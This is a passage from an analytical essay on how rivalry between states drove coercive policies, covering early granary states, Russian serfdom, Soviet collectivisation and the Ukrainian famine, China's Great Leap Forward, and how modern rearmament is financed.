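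A granary also lets a ruler feed people who don't grow food, including forced labourers and the guards who watch them. Archaeologists have dug up huge numbers of small, crude bowls at Uruk, and many suspect that officials used them to hand out grain to forced labourers. Workers who depend on the palace store for food can't easily leave a building site.

But early states may have left some farmers better off. In a model by Mayshar and colleagues, farmers without a state lose grain to bandits. Even a selfish ruler leaves them better off, because he keeps the bandits out and commits to a tax rate low enough that planting is still worthwhile. The result depends on the ruler keeping that commitment, and the team has no data on how much farmers actually lost to bandits.

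### War and the size of societies

A king with enough stored grain could keep an army, and his neighbours had to respond to it. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible reasons why societies became larger and more complex. They used Seshat, a databank on past societies that draws on historians and archaeologists. The best-supported combination was more productive farming and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution*, had already linked the rise of large societies in Africa, Europe and Asia to how long people had farmed and how close they lived to the steppe, the grassland that mounted raiders came from.

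The evidence that war made societies more complex is indirect. Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms through time* explains that the researchers used the sophistication and variety of a society's weapons to represent how intense its conflicts were. But a large state can afford better weapons even in a peaceful century, and may want them for use against its own subjects. In *Is war creative*, Turchin reports on a public debate over the rival view that other processes made societies more complex and war was a side effect of that growth. Iron and cavalry also appeared thousands of years after the first farms and states, so the finding is mainly about the growth of empires.

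Mayshar's team found that productive land made no difference, which appears to conflict with Turchin's result, but the two groups measured different things. Turchin's group used figures for tonnes harvested per hectare, which a state can raise by digging canals, while Mayshar's used figures for what the climate would allow. Neither group measured how people lived, so their results concern only the part of the argument about power.

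### Rivals, power and the chance to refuse

No record survives of the first farmers' motives, but ancient DNA shows that the population of Europe changed greatly as farming spread. This is consistent with larger groups displacing foragers. It is also consistent with a more peaceful history in which migrants with big families settled land that foragers used thinly, and some foragers joined them because they liked how the farmers lived. The genetically predicted height of European farmers later rose, probably partly because they mixed with hunter-gatherers, which suggests that many foragers' descendants came to live in farming villages.

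Farming communities were strong because they had more people, and crowding also spread infections. The poor health itself did not make them stronger. Taxes and forced labour added to power more directly, because they fed soldiers and built walls, but rulers had reason to want grain and servants even when no enemy threatened them. Competition therefore explains taxes and forced labour less well than it explains crowding.

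Communities could refuse grain farming for a long time. *Spread of the cycles* notes that some went back from farming to foraging, and about a quarter of the farming societies in Mayshar's records lived mainly on roots. Foragers on the western Baltic coast had rich fishing and lived near farming villages for roughly a thousand years before they took up farming around 4000 BC. Going back was much harder for a community that had already grown. If a thousand people lived on land that could feed only a hundred foragers, they could not all return to foraging, even if no rival threatened them.

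## Serfdom in Russia: binding peasants to support an army

A ruler who depends on grain needs farmers to stay where they are, but Russian farmers had plenty of empty land to run to. In 1500, peasants could leave their landlords once a year. By 1650, neither they nor their children could leave at all, and within another century landlords could sell them. Serfdom in this form lasted until 1861.

The usual explanation for Russian serfdom is that the state needed cavalry, the cavalry lived off estates, and the estates were worthless without peasants to work them. This explains how serfdom began much better than it explains why the government completed it when it did or kept it for two more centuries.

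### Plenty of land and too few people

From the later fifteenth century, Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden to the west and the Crimean Tatars to the south. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published 1970), the economist Evsey Domar counts 50 years of war with the two western powers between 1492 and 1595, while the fighting with the Tatars never really stopped. The country had little trade or industry, so taxes couldn't pay for enough soldiers. But the government had land, and it gave cavalrymen estates to live on in return for service.

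An estate's income depended on the rent its peasants would pay, and free peasants with empty land nearby would pay almost nothing. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a family farming for itself grows 10 measures of grain a year. A landlord has to leave it nearly all 10, or it will farm elsewhere. If the law forbids it to move, he can take 4 and leave it the 6 it needs to survive. Six families can then support a cavalryman who needs 24 measures a year for his food, horse and weapons. The cavalrymen who petitioned the tsar in 1637 had an average of 5.6 peasant households each, so a man who lost two to a richer neighbour might be unable to serve in the next campaign.

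Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist at once, though any two of them can. The northern American colonies had free land and free farmers, and few people there lived on rents. *Russian Slavery and Serfdom, 1450–1804* (Hellie 2011) describes medieval Russia similarly, with free land everywhere, no serfs and no elite that depended on agriculture. Then the government created such an elite. It also opened up more land by conquering the Volga valley from 1552, and peasants fled there to escape high taxes and the terror of Ivan IV. The cavalrymen could keep their incomes only if the peasants lost their freedom to move.

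VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, an article on serfdom in Bohemia, repeats the standard objection that labour was also scarce in western Europe after the Black Death, yet serfdom declined there because peasants could move to empty holdings. Domar admitted that his model couldn't account for this. He guessed that English landowners never pressed the king together because those who had lost many peasants wanted the survivors free to move, while those who had lost few did not. So scarce labour explains why landlords want serfs, but whether they get them depends on politics.

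### From a rule about debts to the law code of 1649

The first limits on peasants' movement began as a way for monasteries to collect debts and had nothing to do with the army. Around the 1450s, a few monasteries were having trouble recovering loans to peasants. They asked the government to let debtors leave only around St George's Day, 26 November, when the harvest was in and the monks could collect.

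| Date | New rule | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1450s | Debtors of a few monasteries may leave only around St George's Day | The monasteries |
| 1497 | The same limit applies to all peasants | Not known |
| 1580s | In "forbidden years", peasants on some estates may not leave at all | Cavalrymen losing their peasants |
| 1592 | The ban covers all peasants, supposedly for a time | Not known |
| 1590s | A lord has five years to reclaim a runaway | Probably the great landowners |
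| 1637 | The limit rises to nine years | Cavalrymen |
| 1641 | The limit rises again, to as much as fifteen years | Cavalrymen |
| 1649 | The limit disappears | Cavalrymen, after riots in Moscow |

For half a century, the cavalrymen couldn't enforce the ban on peasants' movement. Great landowners lured their peasants away and hid them on scattered estates until the time limit for reclaiming them ran out. One of these landowners in the 1640s was Boris Morozov, who was running the government. State agents also recruited peasants for the frontiers, usually by promising them half the normal taxes. Settling the frontier had a military use too, so Russia's defence did not clearly require keeping everyone in place. Some of the pressure to bind peasants came from villages, which owed their taxes jointly and had to cover the share of anyone who left until the next census.

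Riots in Moscow in 1648 ended the deadlock. They brought down Morozov, and the young tsar called an assembly to approve a new code of laws, the *Sobornoe Ulozhenie*. Its preamble lists the elected delegates, who were nobles, provincial cavalrymen, merchants and townsmen, with no peasants among them. The code required the return of runaways with their wives, children and grain, "without any statute of limitations". Russia's previous war with Poland had ended in 1634 and the next began in 1654, so the timing suggests that fear of disorder at home prompted the code more than fear of a foreign army did.

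### Gunpowder and the old cavalry

In *Enserfment and Military Change in Muscovy* (1971), Richard Hellie studied serfdom alongside the spread of firearms. *The Consequences of the Military Revolution in Muscovy* (2009) defines the early modern military revolution as the replacement of small cavalry forces with "huge gunpowder infantry armies". Russia's landed cavalry suited the older kind of war. Its men trained little, and many still carried bows after 1650. Each brought his own food, so a long campaign could leave them starving.

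For the war of 1632–34, the Russian government hired foreign officers and raised ten regiments of a new type, which it armed and supplied itself. These regiments supplied 17,400 of the 34,500 men sent against the Poles at Smolensk. When the war ended, the government disbanded them and went back to relying on the cavalry. It raised such regiments again after 1654, this time from yearly levies of recruits, and a reform of 1680 reorganised the whole army along the same lines.

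The government finished binding peasants to the cavalrymen's estates fifteen years after it had tried out the forces that would replace the cavalry, and it didn't release the peasants when those forces took over. According to Jesse Clarkson's 1972 review of Hellie's book, Hellie found it almost impossible to explain why the state did not use the change in warfare to "roll back" serfdom, and ended by blaming an overgrown state. Clarkson was scornful of much of the book, and pointed out that Hellie himself called this part speculation.

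The political influence of the cavalrymen seems a better explanation. They were armed and had spent a decade organising petitions, and the government needed their support after the riots. They also wanted serfs for reasons that had little to do with campaigning. In Hellie's account, poor cavalrymen, whom the great families looked down on, wanted people beneath them to command.

The military explanation is still plausible for 1649 itself. The treasury couldn't afford standing regiments in peacetime, and officials who had just gone back to the cavalry may have believed they still needed it. The explanation gets weaker every decade afterwards, because the army increasingly relied on salaried soldiers, who did not need peasants of their own. Yakhshiyan (2020), in *Peasants and landlords in the system of serfdom*, notes that the modernisation of the army in the second half of the century pushed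 out the noble cavalry and moved service to cash pay.

### The burden under Peter the Great

Peter I, who ruled until 1725, made new demands on peasants who couldn't leave. *Serfdom and State Power in Imperial Russia* (Bartlett, 2003) describes how Peter conscripted peasants into the army for life and taxed every male by the head. Landlords were responsible for their serfs' payments, so thousands of them in effect collected taxes for the state without pay. Peasants needed a pass to travel, a control that the Soviet government later revived for its collective farms. Peter also used forced labour in industry. He assigned Tatar villagers on the Volga to cut timber for his navy, and from 1721 factories could hold peasants who were attached to the works.

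These measures paid for a long war against Sweden, and by 1721 Russia had replaced it as the leading power in northern Europe. A century later, after Napoleon's defeat, Russia was the strongest land power on the continent. Bartlett points out that the age of serfdom, from the mid-seventeenth to the mid-nineteenth century, was also the age of Russia's greatest relative power before 1945. Serfdom didn't prevent Russia's rise, but the overlap doesn't show that serfdom caused it, since Russia was also gaining land and people throughout the period.

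Peter the Great broke the original bargain, in which nobles held peasants in return for military service. He turned service estates into private property and paid nobles salaries, though he still made them serve. In 1762 his grandson Peter III ended that duty but let nobles keep their serfs. Five years later Catherine II forbade serfs to petition against their owners, and during her reign she gave about 800,000 people to private landlords. By then serfs supplied both taxes and recruits, and they also had to support owners who might do nothing for the state.

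### What changed after 1861

Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856 to a coalition that included Britain and France, and Alexander II freed the serfs five years later. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, used the reform to measure serfdom's effect on the economy, comparing 46 provinces before and after 1861. Serfs made up 0.1 per cent of the rural population in Arkhangelsk, in the far north, and 83 per cent in Mogilev, in the west, according to their 2017 draft. If serfdom had held output back, growth should have sped up more after abolition in provinces with many serfs than in provinces with few, relative to each province's earlier trend.

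Provinces with many serfs might have differed from others in ways that mattered after 1861. To account for this, the two economists used Catherine's 1764 decision to take over the Orthodox Church's lands and make its serfs state peasants. Areas where monasteries had owned many serfs had fewer serfs a century later, for reasons that had little to do with soil or markets.

According to *This land is my land* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the results, abolition raised Russia's GDP by 17.7 per cent in the second half of the nineteenth century, with gains of 16 per cent in agriculture and 37 per cent in industry. Army records show that men born to former serf families after 1861 grew 0.78 centimetres taller on average than they would have under serfdom, which suggests better food in childhood.

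Three-quarters of the effect of emancipation came within ten years, too fast for new machinery or schools to explain it. Markevich and Zhuravskaya think serfs had been holding back effort. A landlord who saw a good harvest could demand more the following year, which gave serfs a reason to produce less. The law of 1861 fixed what peasants owed, so they could keep anything extra. In provinces where landlords had already kept their demands steady, abolition did not raise grain yields, as this explanation predicts. The land reform that followed cancelled almost half the benefit, because it gave land to village communes, many of which could take a family's strips and redistribute them.

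These figures compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and farm productivity here means grain harvested per grain sown, not output per hour of work. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, also report that income per head across the empire barely rose in the three decades after 1861. They infer that part of the former serfs' gains came from their landlords' incomes. I therefore trust the direction of the results more than their exact size.

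### Why competition took two centuries to end it

If serfdom wasted that much output, pressure from rivals should have ended it long before 1856. It lasted partly because the people who could have ended it would have lost by doing so. In Domar's analysis, an owner gains from freeing his serfs only if the extra output of a free worker exceeds the extra cost of employing one. The serf family in the earlier example grows 10 measures and keeps 6, leaving its owner 4. If the family would grow 12 when free, but the owner would have to pay it 11, freeing it would gain the country 2 measures and lose the owner 3. The family would gain 5, so it could compensate him and still come out ahead. The settlement of 1861 worked roughly like this. The state advanced landlords most of the price of the land, and the peasants were to repay it over 49 years.

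Military power also depends on how much of its output a state can collect. A state that collects an eighth of an output of 100 has 12.5 to spend on war, while one that collects a tenth of 116 has only 11.6. Serfdom may have helped Peter collect more, since landlords delivered taxes and recruits that his few officials could not have gathered. But landlords also kept much of what the treasury might have taken, and once they stopped serving the state, it got little in return for what they kept.

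Russia's neighbours put little pressure on it to abolish serfdom. Prussia, Austria and Poland had serfs too, and Russia's size gave it some protection against other rivals. Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, and Prussia began abolishing serfdom the next year. Russia defeated his invasion in 1812 and kept its serfs for another half-century, though Alexander I had considered freeing them.

By the 1850s Britain and France had steamships and better rifles, and other armies were learning to train men for a few years and send them home as a reserve. Russia could not easily do the same, because a serf who joined the army stopped belonging to his landlord. Training large numbers of men for short periods would have emptied the estates of serfs. Defeat eventually brought reform, as the theory of selection predicts, but only after five or six generations of serfs had lived and died.

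### Poland, Sweden and the towns of the west

Polish landlords bound their peasants even though Poland had no strong central army to support. In 1518 the king stopped hearing peasants' complaints against private landlords, and a law of 1520 required peasants to work unpaid for at least one day a week. Nobles used this labour to grow grain for export through Danzig. Domar thought that migration to the empty lands of Ukraine had made labour scarce in Poland too, but he couldn't establish whether the migration came before serfdom or was an escape from it. Either way, serfdom didn't save the country from partition, and the nobles kept the army small, so military need can't have been the main reason for Polish serfdom.

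In parts of western Europe, paying for war gave some subjects more power over their rulers. Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, summarizes the sociologist Charles Tilly's explanation. Where towns were rich, as in northern Italy and the north-west, rulers needed their money and had to bargain for it, and the towns would not hand over their revenues and liberties to an unchecked king. Where there was little capital to tax or borrow, rulers raised armies by coercion. Russia fits this second pattern well.

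Spruyt doubts that a shortage of capital has to lead to coercion. A ruler could in principle side with the peasants against the landowners. Sweden came close to doing this. Its peasants were never serfs, and they had their own chamber in parliament. In the 1680s the crown took back much of the land it had given to nobles, and groups of farms each agreed to support a soldier, usually by giving him a cottage and a plot of land. This army beat a much larger Russian force at Narva in 1700.

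Sweden is an imperfect comparison. It sold copper and iron abroad, which brought in cash that Russia lacked, and its earlier wars had stripped some parishes of their young men. Lords in its conquered Baltic provinces kept serfs. It also lost the war, to an enemy with several times its population. But Sweden was a poor northern country fighting the same rivals, and it remained a great power for most of a century without enserfing the peasants at home.

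### How far rivalry explains serfdom

Rivalry with other states convincingly explains the first stage of serfdom, when the government paid cavalrymen in land because it had no other way to pay them. Binding the peasants probably added to the state's power then. But the cavalrymen's own demands contributed at least as much as rivalry to the law of 1649, and rivalry explains very little of landlords' power over their serfs after 1762.

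Serfdom clearly harmed peasants' freedom, since people who could once change landlords became property. The material harm is harder to establish. Zhuravskaya and colleagues cite estimates that Russian income per head in the eighteenth century was between 40 and 70 per cent of Britain's but higher than Poland's. By these estimates, it grew from the 1690s to the 1740s, a period that included Peter's heaviest demands, then stagnated and later fell. Bartlett mentions a scholar who thought that Russian peasants of the 1780s lived in "rude abundance". Average incomes are weak evidence of how much of the harvest a serf kept. The heights of children born after 1861 are better evidence, and they suggest a real but modest loss.

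The best evidence that a gentler policy could have worked is Russia's own state peasants. By 1858 they made up about 40 per cent of the rural population of European Russia, nearly as many as the 43 per cent who were serfs. State peasants needed permission to leave, and officials could send them to factories or shipyards. But nobody could legally sell them, they could complain against the officials who governed them, and they paid their dues straight to the treasury. The army took recruits from their villages just as it did from serf villages.

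## Forced industrialisation and rearmament: taking consumption to build power

Peter the Great fought Sweden with grain, timber and recruits, all of which he could take from villages. A twentieth-century army also needed steel, engines and explosives, so a country with little industry had to build factories before it could build weapons. Workers building a steel mill need food for years before the mill produces anything. Unless foreigners lend the money, someone in the country has to consume less in the meantime.

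The numbers below are invented. A country produces 100 units in its first decade and consumes whatever it doesn't invest. In the second decade it produces 90, plus 2 for each unit it invested in the first. It also has to spend 50 on arms in the second decade, because a hostile neighbour will be ready for war by then. In the last column, waste and resistance cut the return on each unit invested from 2 to 1.

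| | Slow | Forced | Forced and badly run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in the first decade | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Consumed in the first decade | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Output in the second decade | 110 | 150 | 120 |
| Consumed after spending 50 on arms | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| Total consumed | 150 | 170 | 140 |

On the forced path, people give up 20 in the first decade and get 40 more in the second. If the government runs the programme badly, they give up the same 20 and get back only 10.

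A ruler who cares about power would rank the three paths differently. Suppose people need at least 65 each decade to stay alive. The slow path leaves at most 45 for arms in the second decade, which is too little to stop the neighbour. Even the badly run path leaves 55. A frightened ruler could therefore prefer a wasteful programme to a slow one, although people consume less under it over the two decades. The waste does not help the ruler, since the well-run programme leaves 85 for arms.

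The example also treats the population as if everyone shared equally. In practice, peasants may go without in the first decade so that city dwellers can live better in the second, and a village may be left with 50 even when the average is 70.

### Ten years to catch up

Under the New Economic Policy, which began in 1921, the Soviet government let peasants farm for themselves and sell their grain. Joseph Stalin, who had won control of the ruling Communist Party by the late 1920s, ended this policy. In 1928 planners published the first five-year plan, which set targets for industry and for how much grain each province would grow and hand over. Late in 1929 the government began forcing peasants to give up their family farms and join large collective ones.

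In *The Tasks of Business Executives*, Stalin (1931) told factory managers why industrialisation had to be fast. He listed the foreigners who had beaten Russia, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese, and blamed every defeat on backwardness. He said the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and had ten years to catch up, "or we shall go under". The managers had raised industrial output by 25 per cent in 1930, against a target of 31 to 32 per cent, and he now wanted a rise of 45 per cent in a single year.

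When Stalin gave the speech in February 1931, Hitler was not yet in power, Japan had not yet seized Manchuria, and no great power was preparing to attack. The speech can look prophetic because Germany invaded ten years and four months later. It is also weak evidence of Stalin's motives, because he needed to give managers who had just missed a target a reason to work harder. As a second reason, he said they had a duty to the workers of the world to make socialism succeed, and he ranked it above their duty to Soviet workers and peasants.

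In an earlier speech, Stalin connected the two motives. He argued that if more advanced countries such as Germany and France had also been communist, the Soviet Union would have been in less danger and rapid industrialisation would have mattered less. Ideology had helped to create the rivalry, since other governments had reason to fear a state that hoped to see them overthrown, but Stalin could still have been genuinely afraid of them.

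### Grain, machines and hunger

The Soviet Union paid for foreign machinery largely with grain. VoxEU's *Stalin and Soviet industrialisation*, in which four economists summarise their own research, calls taking from the peasants an essential part of the policy. The state made them sell their produce below market prices and expected poverty to push them towards jobs in the cities. In March 1930 alone, 1.4 million people took part in more than 6,500 peasant riots, which the government put down by force.

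*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) describes how collectivisation damaged Soviet farming. The government exiled about two million people as kulaks, or rich peasants, who were often the more productive farmers. Many families killed and ate their animals, or neglected them once the collective owned them. Between 1929 and 1932 the country lost 40 per cent of its cattle and 42 per cent of its horses, which pulled the ploughs.

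Officials published inflated harvest figures, so Markevich and colleagues reconstructed the true ones from a secret report to the Soviet leadership. They found that Ukraine's grain harvest fell from 23.2 million tonnes in 1930 to 9.1 million in 1932. The state lowered its demands but still took 4.2 million tonnes, nearly half the crop. Rural Ukraine kept about half a kilogram of grain per person per day, but Soviet guidelines implied that each person needed nearly 0.8 kilograms.

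If a village missed its quota, officials could seize its other food and ban deliveries of goods to it. In January 1933 the Soviet government closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus, another grain region, to stop starving peasants from leaving. Aid to Ukraine in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day.

Estimates of famine deaths across the Soviet Union range from 5 to 10.8 million, including 2.6 to 3.9 million in Ukraine and 1 to 1.5 million in Kazakhstan, mostly ethnic Kazakhs. The range is wide partly because officials failed to register many deaths, including those of infants.

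### Who died, and why

Historians have argued for decades about why Ukraine suffered so badly. Some believe Stalin's government used hunger as a weapon against Ukrainians, though nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine. Others, including R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, have blamed bad weather and a policy that hit every grain region hard, with no bias against Ukrainians as such.

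Markevich and colleagues tested these explanations with figures for 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. No records list the dead by ethnicity, so they compared the rise in deaths with each province's share of Ukrainians in the 1926 census. Deaths rose more where that share was higher, even among provinces that grew the same amount of grain per person. They estimate that a province inhabited only by Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people in the famine than one with no Ukrainians, when the normal death rate was about 21 per 1,000. How much grain a province grew made no clear difference to how many people died there.

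They estimate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people, famine deaths would have been 92 per cent lower in Ukraine and 77 per cent lower across the three republics. They attribute to bias everything that made Ukrainians more likely to die in the famine and that the other variables don't capture, so the estimate doesn't mean that someone intended 92 per cent of the deaths.

Several checks make an innocent explanation hard to believe. The pattern appears among Ukrainians in Russia and Belarus, and between neighbouring districts of the same province. Other minorities died at about the same rate as Russians. In the famine of 1892, under the tsars, death rates were no higher in areas with more Ukrainians, so a lasting difference in how Ukrainians farmed or lived is unlikely to be the cause.

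Markevich and colleagues also found that heavier grain collection explains roughly half of the effect on deaths. In 1932 the state took a share of the harvest about 18 percentage points higher from a wholly Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. Under the 1928 plan, Ukrainian areas were already due to keep less grain than others with the same production target, but nobody would have starved if harvests had been as large as the planners expected. The government may therefore have planned only to keep Ukrainians poorer, and then chosen to keep taking their grain when the harvest failed.

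Weather doesn't seem to explain the fall in Ukraine's harvest. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* cites work in which Naumenko found that weather did not predict it, and that districts with more collective farms had more deaths than similar districts with fewer.

The state also did not need to take so much grain to feed the rest of the country. Without any deliveries to the state, rural Ukraine would have had about 1 kilogram of grain per person per day. Ukraine could also have fed its own cities, and the other republics grew enough for themselves. Rural Ukraine's shortfall works out at roughly two to three million tonnes, and the Soviet Union exported more than 1.5 million tonnes of grain in 1932. Stopping exports would have closed over half the gap, but it would have meant buying less foreign machinery for a year or so.

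### What a gentler plan could have built

The economic historian Robert Allen makes the strongest defence of Stalin's economic record in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* (2005). He argues that the Soviet Union grew fast compared with other countries that were equally poor in the 1920s, and that ordinary people's consumption grew too. He estimates that consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. Calories per head also passed the level of the 1920s, and life expectancy rose by three years for men and five for women.

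In an earlier article, *The Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928–1940*, Allen found that the gains went to city dwellers and people who moved to the cities, while those who stayed in the villages gained nothing on average. Real wages fell in most urban jobs, but average consumption could still rise because a peasant who became a badly paid factory worker consumed much more than before. An average for 1937 also leaves out everyone who had died in 1933.

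Allen, who gives the most favourable modern account of Soviet growth, used a simulation to separate the effects of different policies. It starts from a Soviet economy in which firms hired only workers whose output covered their wages and investment went mostly to consumer goods. Putting far more investment into heavy industry raises output in 1939 by 21 per cent. Letting firms pursue output targets and hire people who would otherwise have had little work adds another 20 per cent. Collectivisation, the policy that did most to cause the famine, then adds only 5 per cent, mainly by driving people into the cities sooner, and leaves consumption per head lower.

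Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2017) are more critical of the whole programme in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*. They fitted a model of farming and industry to the Russian economy of 1885–1913, extended its trends to 1940, and found that the Soviet economy did only slightly better than those trends. Their co-author Sergei Guriev explains why in a Broadstreet interview, *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* At the start of the plans, farming employed 87 per cent of workers but produced 48 per cent of output. Moving a fifth of the workforce into industry should have raised output by 69 per cent if each sector had stayed as productive as before. The workers moved, but productivity fell in both sectors.

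Tsarist industry was inefficient because a few firms dominated it and kept others out. Guriev and his co-authors estimate that without those barriers, income per head in 1940 would have been about 50 per cent higher than the Soviet Union achieved. In an earlier version of their research, published on VoxEU, they estimate that Soviet consumers lost about 24 per cent of consumption between 1928 and 1940, compared with the tsarist trend. Even without the war, and with productivity growth back at its old rate, a person born in 1928 would still have been about 1 per cent worse off over a lifetime.

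These estimates are for a hypothetical Russia with no revolution or civil war. Allen doubts that the tsarist trend would have continued, because it depended on rising wheat prices, and those prices collapsed between the wars. He thinks Russia would more likely have done as badly as India or Latin America. The disagreement probably can't be settled.

Both sides agree about the New Economic Policy, which is a better comparison because it was a real policy that Stalin abandoned. In Allen's simulation, keeping it while investing heavily produced nearly the same output without collective farms. Guriev's team also found that it would have done better than Stalin's programme. Nikolai Bukharin, a party leader, argued for keeping the peasant market and industrialising more slowly, and Stalin removed him from the leadership in November 1929. Peasants had been holding back grain because the state paid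 too little for it. The obvious remedy was to pay them more, but that would have left less for factories.

Total output is a poor measure of military power, though, because it includes goods such as cotton shirts that are no use as weapons. Equitable Growth's *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* objects that Cheremukhin and colleagues give no special credit for the steelworks at Magnitogorsk, which was so far inland that the German army never reached it. The Soviet Union probably did need a lot of heavy industry to survive the war, but that is a reason to build steelworks, not to collectivise farms. In Allen's model, investing in heavy industry and hiring idle workers together produce most of the growth, even when peasants keep their own farms.

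### Rivalry, ideology and distrust

Fear of foreign armies helps explain why the Soviet government wanted steel quickly. It explains the treatment of the villages much less well, and the timing is part of the reason. The government was harshest with the peasants between 1930 and 1933, when an invasion was a distant danger. According to VoxEU, it turned to more balanced policies from about 1935, and farm productivity recovered. Germany was rearming openly by then. If competition had required the earlier methods, the growing threat should have made them harder to give up. (The political terror of 1937–38, which was partly a hunt for supposed foreign agents, fits the theory better.)

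Stalin's private letters during the famine suggest that he was thinking mostly about control. In August 1932 he wrote to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the grain quotas, and that the government "could lose Ukraine". He also warned about agents of Józef Piłsudski, the Polish leader, so he partly feared a foreign rival. In May 1933 he told the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that peasants were waging a "silent war" on the state.

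Markevich and colleagues suggest, in a discussion they call speculative, that the government repressed Ukrainians because they were the largest group on the best grain land and resisted collectivisation hardest. Secret police reports show somewhat more resistance in provinces with more Ukrainians, though chance could produce a difference that large about nine times in a hundred. The bias in deaths was also greatest where grain mattered most. This evidence doesn't rule out plain hostility towards Ukrainians as a motive.

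Grain output in Ukrainian areas had recovered from the famine by 1936, but their rural population was still below its pre-famine level in 1939. From 1933 the government sent more tractors to these areas than to others, apparently to make up for the missing workers, and this reduced what the state lost by having let people die.

### The Great Leap Forward

In November 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev predicted that his country would overtake the United States within fifteen years. Mao Zedong, who was visiting Moscow, announced that China would overtake Britain in the same time, measured mainly by steel production. The next year he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that took millions of farmers away from their fields to build dams and make iron in small furnaces, though much of the iron was useless.

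By the end of the 1950s the Chinese government controlled food completely. It banned private stores of grain, fed villagers in communal kitchens and stopped them from leaving their villages. It sent the grain it collected to cities and reserves, and exported some in exchange for industrial equipment. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, more than any other known famine.

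*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) shows that the countryside had enough food on average. The harvest fell by about 15 per cent per person in 1959, but the countryside still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day after the state took its share. Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that people needed an average of 1,871 calories a day to do heavy work and keep children healthy, and 804 just to survive. The survival figure looks low, but the food supply exceeded even the higher one. Some villages must therefore have had plenty while others starved. Death rates were highest in the regions that grew the most food per person.

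Their explanation is that planners set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. In an invented example, each person needs 100 measures of grain. Planners expect a rich province to grow 200 per person and a poor one 120, so they set quotas equal to the expected surplus, 100 and 20. Both harvests then fall a fifth below the forecast. The rich province grows 160, hands over 100 and keeps 60. The poor province grows 96, hands over 20 and keeps 76, so its people have more to eat than those in the rich province, despite growing much less.

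Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. They cite another study that attributes about 16 per cent to provincial leaders whose political zeal led them to take more grain. False reports made both problems worse. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and the central government had reason to suspect that anyone reporting a shortage was hiding grain. It began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after most of the victims had died. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and ran down reserves of thirty million tonnes, so it had the means to act sooner.

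Competition had little to do with most of this. China did have dangerous enemies. It had fought American troops in Korea, and the United States was protecting Taiwan. But Britain was no threat, and overtaking it in steel was mainly about prestige. Grain exports, which helped pay for foreign machinery, were only about 2 per cent of production in the late 1950s, so they can't account for tens of millions of deaths. After the famine, the government closed the communal kitchens and cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965. It did so while China's alliance with the Soviet Union was collapsing and its military position was getting worse.

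Markevich and colleagues point out that the Chinese famine struck the Communist Party's own rural supporters, including those in the home provinces of its top leaders. Hostility towards the victims, which seems to explain much of what happened in Ukraine, can't be the reason there. The Soviet and Chinese governments both owned the harvest and allowed nobody to contradict them in public. India also put heavy industry first in its 1956 plan, and in 1962 it lost a border war to China. It remained very poor, and many Indians went hungry, but it had opposition parties and a free press and suffered no famine on anything like this scale.

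### Whether rearmament cuts social spending

Most governments that rearm don't own the harvest, so they have to find the money in a budget that also pays for pensions, schools and hospitals. *Guns and butter* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2025) examined 114 periods when military spending rose sharply, in war and in peace, across 20 countries from 1870 to 2022, and found little evidence that governments cut social spending to pay for it. Governments mostly borrowed for wars, and paid for smaller peacetime build-ups with a more even mix of borrowing and taxes.

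This is strong evidence that military competition does not normally make governments take money from social programmes. But Marzian and Trebesch specify in a later version that the figures cover only central governments, so they would miss cuts by the states and cities that run schools in many countries. Social spending might also have grown faster without the build-up. And it can hold steady while people become worse off, for instance in a country that keeps paying pensions while it drafts young men.

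Twenty countries with long budget records are also a poor guide to the rest of the world. The IMF's *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026) covers large build-ups in 164 countries since the Second World War. It warns, in the text reprinted by Global Issues (2026), that social protection, health and education tend to suffer when governments pay by changing their budget priorities. The Center for Global Development, an American research organisation, says this often happens in developing countries that have little room to borrow. The two sets of findings are compatible, because governments seem to protect social spending when they can borrow or raise taxes and to cut it when they can't.

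Europe is now testing this. The Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025) ranks the current build-up in NATO countries among the largest in Western industrialised countries in 150 years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom*, military spending rose by 14 per cent in Europe and 8.1 per cent in Asia in 2025, and many leaders showed no interest in seriously cutting popular programmes. In May 2025, the World Economic Forum (2025) reported that chief economists expected governments to pay mainly by borrowing. Germany had changed its constitution that March to exempt most military spending from its debt limit.

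So far this matches the historical pattern, but some of the cost has fallen on people with little political influence. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would pay for more defence by cutting foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income. This cut would not appear in a study of domestic social spending, although it may close clinics abroad. To help pay for defence, Denmark instead abolished a public holiday from 2024, so that people would work an extra day and pay more tax.

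### How taxes and debt change who pays

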